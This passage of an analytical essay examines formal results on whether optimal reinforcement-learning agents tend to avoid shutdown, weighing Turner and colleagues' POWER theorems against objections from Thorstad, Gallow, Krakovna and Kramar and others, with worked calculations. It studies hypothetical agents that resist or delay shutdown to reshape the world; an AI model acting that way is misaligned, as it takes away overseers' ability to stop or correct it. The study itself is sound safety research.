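The loss from permanent shutdown grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), but the loss from a pause never exceeds 1.4. More generally, if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a detour of k steps reduces total discounted reward by at most k. A farsighted agent still has a reason to avoid the interruption, but the loss is small compared with the total reward at stake.

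Turner and colleagues prove a similar bound for POWER, their average of optimal value over reward functions. Suppose all rewards lie between b and c, and the agent can move from s to s′ and from s′ to s in one step with certainty. Their Proposition 5.5 is then

|POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s′, γ)| ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ).

To see why, suppose s has more POWER than s′. An agent at s′ can move to s, where it collects at least b, and then has all the options of s one step late. This gives

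POWER(s′, γ) ≥ (1 − γ)b + γ POWER(s, γ).

The gap is therefore at most (1 − γ)(POWER(s, γ) − b), and POWER can't exceed c.

L1 and L2 are a pair of this kind. The agent can stay at L1 but must leave L2, so L1 has slightly more POWER. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, the values are 0.588 and 0.579, a gap of about 0.009, which is within the bound of 0.1. At γ = 0.99 the gap is below 0.001, and as γ approaches 1 both values approach 7/12. Off has a POWER of 1/2 at every γ. Its gap from L1 doesn't shrink to zero, because the agent can't get from Off to L1.

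If the agent can get from either state to the other in at most k steps, repeating the argument gives a bound of (c − b)(1 − γᵏ). For ten steps, the bound is about 1% of the reward range at γ = 0.999 but 65% at γ = 0.9. Whether a move is reversible in practice therefore depends on how long it takes to undo compared with how far ahead the agent looks. For an agent with γ = 0.99, a move that takes a thousand steps to undo is effectively permanent.

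### More options are not enough

In the choice between north and north-east, the action that led to more options was optimal less often. Reversible moves can have the same effect. Suppose an agent can stay in any of four states, Z, S, A and B. It can move back and forth between S and Z, but the moves from S to A and from A to B are one-way.

An agent at S can still reach all four states if it goes to Z, but only A and B if it goes to A. However, with IID rewards from a continuous distribution and γ close to 1, going to Z is optimal only if Z has the highest reward, which has probability 1/4. Going to A is optimal if either A or B has the highest reward, which has probability 1/2. The agent can reach most of the states without going through Z, so going there to keep them open only delays it.

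Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the paper, came up with this example while revising a newsletter summary of the results. After a reader objected to his wording, he added the condition that the two actions lead to disjoint parts of the state space.

Thorstad restates the result that holds at every discount factor with a related condition, that the agent can reach the states on either side only by taking one of the two actions being compared. He then summarizes the result as meaning that it is usually better to move to states with more options, which is true only under that condition. The condition fails in the four-state example because the agent can stay at S for a step and then go to A.

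### A risk of shutdown that no action can lower

In an environment where the agent can undo everything, its next move doesn't matter because every long-run outcome stays available. If instead every step in a live state carries the same positive probability of shutdown, whatever the agent does, then shutdown is certain in the long run. The only recurrent state distribution is "always Off", so all policies have the same average reward under any reward function. The shutdown corollary doesn't apply, because the agent can't be certain of staying in any other state.

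An agent with γ below 1 still has preferences, because it cares about what happens before shutdown. Let r₀ be the reward of Off, so that being in Off is worth r₀/(1 − γ). In an otherwise deterministic environment, the best value v(s) of a live state satisfies

v(s) = R(s) + γ[(1 − p) × (the largest v among the states the agent can choose) + p × r₀/(1 − γ)].

Now let u(s) = v(s) − r₀/(1 − γ), which measures how much better s is than Off. Substituting this into the equation gives

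u(s) = R(s) − r₀ + γ(1 − p) × (the largest u among the states the agent can choose).

This is the Bellman equation for an agent that faces no risk, has a discount factor of γ(1 − p), and receives r₀ less in every state. Subtracting r₀ from every reward doesn't change which policies are best, so the agent behaves exactly as if there were no risk and its discount factor were γ(1 − p). This remains true if it can also shut itself down, since u is 0 at Off in both versions.

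If every live step carries a risk p, the agent's effective discount factor can't exceed 1 − p, however farsighted the agent is. In the corridor with ten unrewarded states and two live endings, suppose the risk is 10% at every live step, including at the endings. An agent that barely discounts then chooses immediate shutdown most of the time, as often as an agent with γ = 0.9 that faces no risk.

The theorem assumes that the agent looks infinitely far ahead, and the environments in its examples have no background risk. The result of combining these two idealisations depends on which limit we take first. Weighting each step by its discount, the expected share of time that the agent spends alive, if it never shuts itself down, is

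(1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

| γ | p | Share of discounted time alive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 99.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 50.3% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 1.0% |

If p goes to 0 first, the share becomes 1 at every γ, and letting γ approach 1 afterwards gives the usual theorem. If γ goes to 1 first, the share falls to 0 for every positive p, and all policies tie. If both change together with p = 1 − γ, the share tends to one half. The limit depends on whether the agent's horizon, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, is short or long compared with its expected lifetime of about 1/p steps.

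Any physical machine has some risk of failure that it can't remove, so the average-reward result, taken literally, applies to none of them. Such a machine can still have reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose it can lower its risk from 1% to 0.1% per step by first going through ten unrewarded steps at the higher risk. "Always Off" is the only recurrent state distribution (RSD) either way, so lowering the risk doesn't change the average reward. But if being alive earns 1 per step and Off earns 0, an agent with γ very close to 1 expects a total reward of about 100 at the higher risk and 1,000 at the lower one. It has a 90.4% chance of surviving the ten steps, so taking them gives an expected reward of about 904, and the agent takes them.

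### Random outcomes and exact copies

Randomness can also keep the theorem from applying when shutdown is avoidable. The theorem requires one set of RSDs to contain an exact copy of another, so the probabilities have to match as well as the number of outcomes.

Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers. The left lever leads to one terminal state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3. The right lever leads to two other terminal states with the same probabilities. Swapping the two pairs of states swaps the levers, so neither lever can be optimal for more of the reward functions in any orbit than the other. If we change the right lever's probabilities to 0.69 and 0.31, no permutation of the states turns one lever into the other, and the theorem no longer applies.

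The even split disappears too. There are twelve ways to assign rewards of 1, 0.695, 0.695 and 0 to the four states, and the left lever is better in seven of them and the right lever in five. With rewards of 1, 0.305, 0.305 and 0, the right lever is better in seven and the left in five. So neither lever is at least as good as the other for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues list "almost similar" sets of RSDs as a topic for future work. Extending the theorem to cover small mismatches would mean allowing for small reversals like these.

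Larger errors are possible when each option can lead to many different endings by chance. A commenter on one of Turner's posts gave the example of Pac-Man with a ghost that moves at random. The final screen shows where the ghosts are, so a player who survives now can't be certain of reaching any particular "game over" screen later. The corollary requires that certainty, so the paper's argument that average-optimal players tend not to die immediately depends on the ghosts moving predictably.

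Suppose each ending's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent can accept one ending now or choose among nine alternatives. If each alternative leads to a single known ending, accepting the immediate ending is optimal with probability 10%. If each alternative instead leads to one of a hundred endings of its own, chosen at random, its average reward will almost always be close to one half. Accepting the immediate ending is then optimal with probability about 46%, so the advantage of having nine alternatives nearly vanishes. A real player would keep more of that advantage by watching the ghosts and reacting, but an agent that has chosen one of these lotteries can do nothing more.

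### The dispute over which environments qualify

The same commenter, who reported spending more than forty hours on the paper and discussions of it, also complained more broadly that it gives no simple description of the MDPs its main theorems cover and does not explain why it is useful to prove things about those MDPs in particular. The commenter counted about nineteen definitions that a reader needs to understand the theorems.

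The commenter's counterexample has five states in a row, the last of which represents shutdown. In each of the first four, the agent can stay or move to the next state, but it can't go back. The table gives the probability that moving on is optimal and the POWER of each state, for independent, uniformly distributed rewards as γ approaches 1.

| State | Probability that moving on is optimal | POWER |
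| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4/5 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5 (shutdown) | – | 1/2 |

(The probabilities for states 2 to 4 apply to an agent that is already there, without assuming anything about the rewards behind it.)

Every move loses POWER, yet in each of the first three states, moving on is optimal for most reward functions. Someone watching the agent would usually see it move closer to shutdown. Turner replied that average-optimal agents still tend to end up in one of the first four states. He is right, because an agent that starts in state 1 reaches shutdown with probability 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/5. But the commenter was right that the theorem doesn't support the natural reading of the paper's abstract, which is that the agent should seek power at each step.

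Turner explained that the street violates the requirement that cycles be disjoint. Staying put for now doesn't rule out any later endings, so the agent isn't choosing between separate sets. He agreed that the paper should state this principle, and the published version does so in its passage on forks. He said he had concentrated on survival because death meets the requirement automatically, since a dead agent can't do anything a living one can.

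The commenter also objected to a suggestion in a draft of the paper that optimal policies for a robot in a room with a vase tend to avoid breaking it. The commenter pointed out that swapping the intact-vase and broken-vase versions of every state turns every goal that favours keeping the vase into one that favours breaking it. Turner answered that he had meant only the robot's next action, and the published sentence includes the word "immediately".

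This makes the claim easier to defend but weaker. If the robot can break the vase at any time, an agent that maximises average reward loses nothing by leaving it intact for now. An agent that discounts may lose reward by waiting. If the only states are "intact" and "broken", and the agent can stay in either, then breaking the vase at once is optimal for exactly half of the reward functions that give the two states different rewards, at every discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

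Turner and colleagues describe in general terms where the theorem applies. They argue that environments in reinforcement learning tend to be spatially regular and to factorise, meaning that one can describe a state by listing the values of several separate features. In their example, a robot can move through three similar rooms, and its position consists of a room number and a place within the room. Changing only the room number turns the RSDs of one room into those of another.

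The example works best if the robot can stand still anywhere. Patrolling two rooms is then dominated, just as alternating between R1 and R2 is, so every non-dominated RSD belongs to a single room. If the robot has to keep moving, its best option may be to step back and forth through a doorway. That cycle includes a state from each room and belongs to neither, so we can't use the theorem to compare the two rooms in isolation. If the doors stay open, even a valid comparison predicts only which room the robot tends to end up in. For the comparison to predict the robot's next move, a door must lock behind the robot.

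For shutdown, the corollary's conditions briefly answer the commenter's question, as long as the agent can't leave Off. The general theorem still requires checking each environment. Turner's main defence was that he could nearly always apply his results to the environments he thought of. That is some evidence that the class is useful, but the environments people think of are often games and grids designed to be regular. Turner also wrote that randomly generated environments are unlikely to meet the conditions.

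## The assumed distribution over reward functions

Even if an environment meets all of the theorem's conditions, we can't work out how likely a particular agent is to avoid shutdown without knowing which reward functions it might have. The theorem covers every probability distribution over reward functions, but its conclusion is only guaranteed for most of the rearranged versions of each distribution, and the version that describes a real agent may be one of the exceptions.

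### When we know that the agent wants shutdown

If we are certain that the reward is 1 in Off and 0 everywhere else, an average-optimal agent shuts down. It does so even though, in the six-state graph, the beliefs in this one's orbit favour staying on by four to one.

Turner and colleagues note that this distribution also gives Off a POWER of 1, the highest possible value. L1 and R1 have a POWER of 0, so the ranking is the reverse of the one under uniform rewards.

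"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" qualifies its conclusion in the discussion section. Turner and colleagues expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking in these environments if we know nothing else about it. But they point out that we usually do know something, since the people who build an AI system generally aim for rewards that lead to good behaviour. They add that those people may still struggle to find a member of the orbit that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

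Shah used shopping to illustrate the problem. One shop sells books and video games, and a supermarket sells food, plants and tools. For every set of tastes that favours the shop, we can construct another that favours the supermarket by giving food the value that books had. If we know that the shopper likes books and cares little about food, the constructed tastes are irrelevant.

A small calculation shows how much deliberate design could matter. Suppose the designers succeed with probability q in making shutdown the best ending at Start. If they fail, each state's reward is an independent uniform draw, and shutdown is best with probability 113/480, as before. Shutdown is then optimal with probability

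q + (1 − q) × 113/480,

which is more than one half once q exceeds about 35%. If the environment has a hundred live 1-cycles and no other live options, a failure almost always means that the agent avoids shutdown, and q has to exceed about 49.5%. Adding still more live endings can't push this figure above 50%. Beyond a certain point, the designers' rate of success matters far more than the number of endings.

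### Rewards that vary together

With IID rewards, Off is best against k live 1-cycles with probability 1/(k + 1), but correlation among the live states can change this.

Suppose instead that all the live endings share one reward, and that Off has a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Off is best when its reward is higher than the shared one, which happens half the time, however many live endings there are. Each state's reward, taken alone, has the same distribution as in the IID case, so the difference is entirely due to the correlation.

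The theorem still holds here. Ignoring Start, the orbit of this belief has k + 1 members, which differ in which ending has the independent reward. If a live ending has it, and there are at least two live endings, Off shares its reward with a different live ending. Staying on is then always optimal, while shutting down is optimal only half the time, so staying on is more likely to be optimal under these k members. Under the remaining member, which is our actual belief, Off has the independent reward and the two probabilities are equal.

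Partial correlation has a weaker effect. The table below gives the probability that Off is best. In the middle column, each live ending's reward is the average of two draws, one shared by all live endings and one specific to that ending. Off's reward is the average of two separate draws. All draws are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

| Live endings | Independent rewards | Half shared | Fully shared |
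| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 38.3% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 21.9% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 17.2% | 50.0% |
| Limit | 0% | 16.7% | 50.0% |

If the live rewards are half shared, Off is best at least one time in six, however many live endings there are, because even the best live ending can't make up for a low shared part. This effect comes from a correlation among the live endings that doesn't extend to Off. If Off has the same shared part, the effect disappears, because adding the same amount to every ending doesn't change which is best. Off's probability of being best is then 1/(k + 1) again.

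### Goals that depend on features

Such correlations arise whenever rewards depend on features that many states share. Turner discussed this problem in a later post about realistic objectives, such as eating dots in Pac-Man, scoring touchdowns in football or solving a Rubik's cube with a robot hand. Permuting the rewards of individual states usually produces a goal that gives one state a high reward and a similar state a low one, with no simple rule behind the difference. Designers would hardly ever specify such a goal, so the set of realistic goals is not closed under permutation, and the orbit count includes many goals that no one would choose.

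Turner solves this by permuting the weights on features instead of the rewards of states. In one of his examples, the agent can go left, where the terminal states are a triangle and an empty square, or right, where they are a circle, a star and an empty square. The reward depends only on the shape in the agent's square. If we permute the weights on the three shapes, the left is strictly better in at most a third of the arrangements, which is a stronger result than the state-by-state theorem's bound of at most half.

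Restricting the possible reward functions can also remove the result altogether. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's x and y coordinates. Going left leads to (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) and (1, 1). If both weights are −1, left is better. Swapping two equal weights has no effect, so this is the only reward function in its orbit. If rewards were assigned to individual states instead, left could not be better for most of an orbit, because each side has two states. Likewise, the two-state side in the shapes example could not be better than the three-state side for most of an orbit.

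Turner also mentions a goal that depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead, which is again the case of the fully shared reward. Such a goal has two weights, one for being alive and one for being dead. Swapping them produces an even split between goals that favour survival and goals that favour death, even if rewards assigned to individual states would favour survival by a thousand to one.

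Turner considers a StarCraft II agent whose reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end of the game, with the opponent's play fixed. If any resource has a positive weight, a competent agent learns to collect it, which requires surviving. If all the weights are negative, the agent learns to get rid of its resources and then has no incentive to avoid losing. Permuting these weights leaves them all negative, so a whole family of goals gives the agent no incentive to survive. A reader objected that an agent starting with a large stock might first have to defeat its opponent to spend it undisturbed. Turner agreed that this could happen in other games, but said it doesn't in StarCraft as actually played.

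He concluded that methods of specifying objectives are expressive enough for the results to apply in appropriate situations. That may be true, but it needs checking for each set of features.

### Whether simple goals are safer

Another approach is a simplicity prior, which gives every reward function some probability but favours simple ones. Each function's weight is 2⁻ᵇ, where b is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

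Turner argued in 2021 that a prior that halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length must leave some probability for power-seeking. Any program for a reward function that favours shutdown can be extended with a routine that searches for a permutation meeting the theorem's conditions and applies it to the rewards. The extended program computes a reward function that favours staying on. If the routine adds c bits, the reward functions that favour staying on have at least 2⁻ᶜ times the total weight of those that favour shutdown.

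This bound uses only one permutation, but the environment may have many suitable ones. In a discussion with readers, Shah suggested that for every reward function that favours shutdown there would be N that favour avoiding it, each only slightly more complex. Together, the N functions might then outweigh the original. A reader replied that the program also needs about log₂ N bits to specify which of the N permutations to apply.

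Suppose the original reward function has weight w and there are 1,024 suitable permutations. Specifying one of them takes 10 bits, so under this argument each permuted function has a guaranteed weight of only w × 2⁻ᶜ/1,024. Together, all 1,024 have a guaranteed weight of w × 2⁻ᶜ, the same as if there were only one permutation.

Shah accepted the correction but at first thought it changed little. Avoiding shutdown would still be guaranteed almost as much weight as shutting down, and its true weight was probably higher than that minimum. The reader answered that c is not small, because the routine needs a description of the whole environment to check the permutations. That description would take well over 100 bits even for a very simple environment, and 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is less than 10⁻³⁰.

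Shah then retracted the claim, noting on his original comment that similar results would probably still hold in practice, but that the case was weaker than he had thought and the effect was probably weaker too. Turner corrected his own post for the same reason. He had treated c as the same for every environment, which is right only if the routine is given a description of the environment and doesn't have to contain one. He left open another argument, that if a reward function favours shutdown, at least half of its permutations lead to power-seeking, and those permutations can't all be complex.

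The shutdown corollary needs only a swap of Off with one other 1-cycle, so a program can name the two states instead of searching for them. In an environment with a million numbered states, nearly all of them 1-cycles, each name takes about 20 bits. The million possible partners offset the 20 bits that name the partner, but nothing offsets the 20 bits that name Off. The guaranteed weight of the goals that favour avoiding shutdown is then about a millionth of the weight of the goals that favour shutdown, before counting any bits for the swap itself.

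These bounds cover only programs that start from a shutdown goal and rearrange it, and many goals that favour staying on have shorter programs. For example, a reward of 1 in R2 and 0 elsewhere is about as easy to describe as a reward of 1 in Off and 0 elsewhere. The bounds therefore don't imply that simple goals favour shutdown.

But which goals count as simple depends on the programming language, and Turner acknowledged that some languages might make goals without power-seeking especially short. For example, suppose each goal gives a reward of 1 to one ending and 0 to the others. If all k + 1 endings have names of the same length, the goal rewards shutdown with probability 1/(k + 1). If the names are instead 1, 01, 001 and so on, and shutdown has the shortest, the goal is more likely to reward shutdown than all the other endings combined, however many there are. A simplicity prior therefore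 doesn't settle whether optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown unless it also specifies how the agent's goal is represented.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad doubts that permuted values are relevant. He argues that an agent acts on the values it has, and that what it would do with permuted values is little evidence of what it will do. He calls such facts "motivationally inert".

His example uses Turner and colleagues' original graph, with the extra entry states. The top row gives the agent's values, and each other row swaps Off's value with that of one live state.

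| Off | Start | Left entry | Other left states | Right entry | Other right states | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2, 2 | 0 | 1, 1 | Shut down |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2, 2 | 0 | 1, 3 | Go right |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3, 2 | 0 | 1, 1 | Go left |

The eight values can be arranged in 1,680 ways. Under average reward, staying on is strictly better in 1,210 of these and shutting down in 321, and the other 149 are ties. Thorstad accepts that most arrangements favour avoiding shutdown. But he disputes that the agent in the top row is therefore lucky, as if it could just as easily have ended up with any other arrangement.

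He compares the agent with himself when he can either help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Different parents, genes and upbringing might have changed him in many ways, but he doesn't think they could easily have swapped those two values. He then adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. Now 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four actions give a crime the highest value, compared with one of two before. Yet having more crimes to choose from doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

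Thorstad thinks the same applies to an agent that can learn values and has reasonably good, though imperfect, training. He argues that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

The example shows that a count of permutations is not a probability. It less clearly shows that AI systems are safe, because we know a great deal about how people come to value helping over robbing. Thorstad notes that the model contains no learning or training, which makes it hard to say how easily an agent could have had other values. That depends on which of the agent's values its training has determined.

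### Permuting only what training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, add training to the model. They divide the states into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. They assume that the agent has learned a reward function for which its behaviour in training is optimal, and they call the set of all such functions the training-compatible goal set.

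One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end fit the training equally well. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar keep the rewards of the training states fixed and permute only those of the unseen states. They argue that this always produces another training-compatible goal. This is true if the agent couldn't have reached the unseen states from the training states. Otherwise, a permutation might put a high reward next to a path the agent took in training, so that staying on the path would no longer be optimal.

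They then place the agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on. Their proof swaps the reward of the shutdown state with that of a recurrent state, which the agent can reach and keep revisiting. Let V be the expected discounted number of visits to the recurrent state, with a visit on the next step counting as 1. The shutdown reward, r, counts only once. If shutting down is optimal, r must be at least V times the recurrent state's reward. If V is greater than 1 and that reward is positive, r is larger than that reward. After the swap, carrying on earns at least V × r, while shutting down earns the smaller reward, so shutting down is no longer optimal.

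V grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so each recurrent state has a threshold value of γ above which V exceeds 1. If γ is above the thresholds of n reachable recurrent states, Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies with n swaps, so the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals in each orbit.

Counting the shutdown reward only once makes this threshold much easier to reach. In the corridor of ten unrewarded states that leads to two live endings, V = γ¹⁰/(1 − γ) for either ending, which exceeds 1 once γ is above about 0.835. At γ = 0.9, with uniform rewards for Off and the two endings, shutting down is optimal in only 2.7% of draws. When Off gave its reward at every step, the figure was 76.8%.

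Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. If every state has a reward of −1, shutting down yields −1 once, while carrying on yields −1 at every step. Shutting down is then optimal, and permuting the rewards can't change that because they are all equal.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can't return to any training state and that the shutdown state did not appear in training. If training has already determined the reward for shutdown, the proof can't swap it with another state's reward. Thorstad's objection is therefore strongest when the agent's training included shutdown, and the theorem is most relevant to an agent that first encounters shutdown in an unfamiliar setting.

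Assuming that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set brings back the original problem. The conclusion needs only a slightly weaker assumption, that permuting the rewards of unseen states doesn't change how likely a goal is. But a trained agent usually applies what it has learned to new states. In CoinRun, the agent pursued a feature it had learned in training, though not the one its designers intended, rather than behaving as though the new states had random rewards. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal among their simplifying assumptions and call for research on how likely these are to hold.

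### Random desires without an MDP

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow studies random goals using decision theory instead of MDPs. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires assign a number to every complete way the world could turn out. He assumes for the sake of argument that these desires are as if drawn at random, although he thinks it reasonable to suppose that training an agent for a task would make it more likely to want to perform that task.

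In Gallow's model, the values an agent assigns to different outcomes are independent and symmetrically distributed around the same mean. An outcome includes which action the agent took, so the agent may prefer one route to another even if both lead to the same prize.

Any two actions are then equally likely to be the better one. With three or more actions, their probabilities of being the best can differ, but each of n actions has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen, or at least 25% for three actions.

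Gallow does find a bias towards keeping options open. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize each day, and can either take it and end the game or wait for the next. With n prizes whose values have the same distribution, waiting is the better choice with probability (n − 1)/n. An average-optimal agent choosing between Off and n − 1 other endings avoids Off with the same probability. This is consistent with the even split between any two plans, because nearly all plans begin with waiting.

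He also finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. If desires follow a normal distribution, the expected value of an action with many possible outcomes varies less, because high and low values partly cancel. The expected value of an action with four equally likely outcomes varies half as much as that of an action with one certain outcome, so it is less likely to be the highest.

The two biases can conflict. If the agent can accept a certain outcome now or wait and choose between two four-way lotteries, waiting is better with probability 60%, compared with 67% if both later options had certain outcomes. The agent can even tend to prefer a smaller set of options to a larger one. Suppose one path offers two certain outcomes and another offers three lotteries, each over a huge number of outcomes. Each lottery is worth close to the average, while at least one of the two certain outcomes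 is above average with probability 75%, so the agent usually takes the path with fewer options.

A bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game with the agent alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing allows many more plans than the safe option does, so an agent with random desires is much more likely to play. In the shutdown examples, by contrast, Off ends all further choice, so keeping options open and surviving coincide.

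Gallow adds that an action can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion favour round numbers, but that doesn't make 500,000,000 a likely choice. He concludes that assuming random desires gives at best weak support to the claim that a superintelligent machine would probably cause a catastrophe, and that finding out which desires AI systems will have takes empirical work.

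Gallow wrote to readers of an earlier draft that he had no idea which of the two biases would be stronger in a given decision with many options. He regarded his account of rational choice as standard, and said that critics should object to his probability distribution over desires. He added that anyone who did should tell him which distribution to use instead.

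## Shutdown as one absorbing state, or as a world that goes on

The shutdown corollary counts permuted rewards, which requires a list of states to permute them over. In its list, Off is one inescapable state with its own reward. Representing shutdown as many states, or setting its reward to zero in advance, can reverse the result.

### Dreamland

Thorstad asks what happens if we replace the shutdown state with a large network of states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move from any dream state to any other in one step, but it can never leave the network. Each dream state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. (The argument also needs a loop at each dream state, so that the agent can stay there.)

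In the six-state graph, two dream states are enough to match the right-hand side exactly, because R1 and R2 are also fully connected and both have loops. At every discount factor, each orbit then contains as many reward functions that favour entering Dreamland over going right as reward functions that favour the reverse. With a third dream state, the comparison favours Dreamland. With four, Dreamland contains a copy of every RSD on both live sides together. By the theorem on sets of cycles, for most distributions over reward functions, Dreamland is then at least as likely to be average-optimal as the whole live part of the graph.

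Suppose the agent can stay in any of N dream states or any of k live states, and has no other non-dominated RSDs. If rewards are IID from a continuous distribution, the highest reward is in Dreamland with probability N/(N + k). With nine live states, this probability is 10% for one dream state, 50% for nine and 99% for 891.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, the threat is easy to remove, because designers could teach their agents about Dreamland. They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but he thinks it abandons the style of argument behind the shutdown result. If an agent would treat a huge network much like a single state, we can't infer much from the fact that shutdown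 is a single state.

Even if we accept the conclusion, the threat is harder to remove than Thorstad suggests. An agent in Dreamland is still running, so someone has to keep its computer on. If people are certain to cut the power eventually and the agent can't prevent it, every path through Dreamland ends in the same Off state, and Dreamland adds only one RSD however many states it has. If the agent can prevent it, the shutdown corollary applies inside Dreamland, and average-optimal agents tend to keep the power on. Dreamland therefore works only if its designers are willing to run it forever, and only for agents that value some kinds of sheep-counting more than others.

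### What counts as a separate state

In *MDPs are not subjective*, a reply to critics who thought his results depended on arbitrary modelling decisions, Turner had already accepted the formal part of the conclusion. In Pac-Man, the critics' worry would be that the screen after a death might actually represent "5 googolplex" different terminal states (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). Turner agreed that optimal policies would then tend to make Pac-Man die immediately, because dying would provide so many choices.

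He denied that a modeller is free to imagine those extra states. A trained policy takes in an observation, such as a camera image or game screen, and outputs an action, such as a number sent to a motor. Its designers decide how to encode both. If the next observation depends only on the present one and the latest action, these encodings and the environment's behaviour together determine the MDP. Anyone who splits Pac-Man's death screen into 5 googolplex states is therefore making a false claim about the encoding.

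A reader objected that this only moves the decision to the choice of encoding. One could encode Pac-Man with three states (the start, death, and living happily ever after), and survival would then have no numerical advantage. Turner replied that he was making predictions about agents people will actually build, so the choice of encoding is one more fact to be uncertain about.

That seems to answer the charge of subjectivity, but it doesn't fully answer Thorstad. An encoding limits which states a reward function can distinguish, but most goals distinguish far fewer states than the encoding allows. A black-and-white camera with 10,000 pixels can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different images, and nobody would give a robot a goal that assigns an unrelated reward to each.

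The best reply to Dreamland is to divide states by what could plausibly matter to a goal. Suppose all the dream states share a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.95, and each adds its own independent uniform draw between 0 and 0.05. Suppose also that there are nine live endings, whose rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The best state is then in Dreamland with probability 8.3% if Dreamland has one state, and at most 10.5% however many it has. If all the rewards were instead independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a thousand dream states would raise the probability to 99.1%, so the similarity of the dream states removes nearly all the advantage of their number.

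But we have to apply the same rule to the live states. Suppose goals distinguish only h kinds of dream state and g kinds of live ending, and the rewards of the different kinds are IID. Dreamland is then best with probability h/(h + g), however many individual states each kind contains. If h is 1 and g is 9, the probability is 10%. If both are 1, it is 50%, as it was for goals that depend only on whether the agent is alive or dead.

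So the reply saves the original result only if goals distinguish many more endings in which the agent keeps running than ways of being shut down. There is reason to expect this, since designers mostly give their systems goals about the outside world, which a running agent can change in many ways. Few of those goals depend on what a computer does while idle. But this argument relies on assumptions about what agents want, which the permutation count was meant to avoid. Christian Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but argues that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals.

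### When the world stays as the agent left it

If goals are about the outside world, we should also question whether Off is a single state. A robot can be off in a kitchen with a fresh cup of coffee or in one that is on fire, and the two differ in value under many goals.

Suppose the world has m possible configurations. While running, the agent can stay in its current configuration or move to any other. It can also shut down, which freezes the world in its current configuration forever. This gives m live states and m off-states, each with its own reward. Each of these 2m states forms a 1-cycle, and the longer cycles are dominated.

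If rewards are IID from a continuous distribution, each of the 2m endings is equally likely to be the best. Shutting down immediately leads to only one of them, so it leads to the best one with probability 1/(2m). But m of the endings are off-states, so the best ending is an off-state with probability 1/2. With 50 configurations (m = 50), an average-optimal agent shuts down immediately in 1% of cases, moves the world into a different configuration before shutting down in 49%, and stays on permanently in 50%.

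The even split holds in every orbit, not only on average, because swapping the reward of each live state with that of its frozen twin turns every reward function whose best ending is live into one whose best ending is off, and vice versa. The only remaining tendency is to delay shutdown.

The "game over" states in Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example are of this kind, since each shows the final board. In their abstract, Turner and Tadepalli write that most reward functions have an optimal policy that seeks power by "keeping options open and staying alive". They are more careful when they later discuss Pac-Man, where they write that the agent avoids immediate death "in order to navigate to a future terminal state". Only the second description allows for the later ending to be a death too.

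Delay can still be dangerous. In Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem, designers want an agent that shuts down when asked, at least where its actions would lead to catastrophe. An agent that intends to shut down only after it has rearranged the world to its liking doesn't do this. In the example with 50 configurations, a request at any given moment comes at the wrong time for the agent in 99% of cases.

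If the agent's goal depends only on the configuration of the world, each off-state has the same reward as the corresponding on-state. Shutting down is then never strictly better than staying on, but it is just as good once the world is in the best configuration. This is close to LeCun's view that the coffee robot has no further reason to preserve itself once the coffee has arrived, though the robot does have a reason to stay on until then.

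### When the world keeps changing

LeCun's view depends on the coffee staying where it is. After a real shutdown the world goes on, and people or other processes may undo what the agent has done.

Suppose that after shutdown the world passes through all m configurations equally often, and that the goal again depends only on the configuration. Shutting down then earns the mean of the m rewards, whereas a running agent can keep the world in the best configuration and earn the highest reward. Unless all the rewards are equal, the highest is greater than the mean, so staying on is strictly better, even if every reward is negative. This result is much stronger than the shutdown corollary, and its proof doesn't use permutations.

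The table compares these models for 50 configurations, average reward and rewards drawn independently from a continuous distribution.

| What happens after shutdown | Chance that shutting down now leads to the unique best ending | Chance that being off is part of the unique best ending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The world enters one Off state, whatever came before | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| The world freezes, and live and frozen versions have separate rewards | 1.0% | 50.0% |
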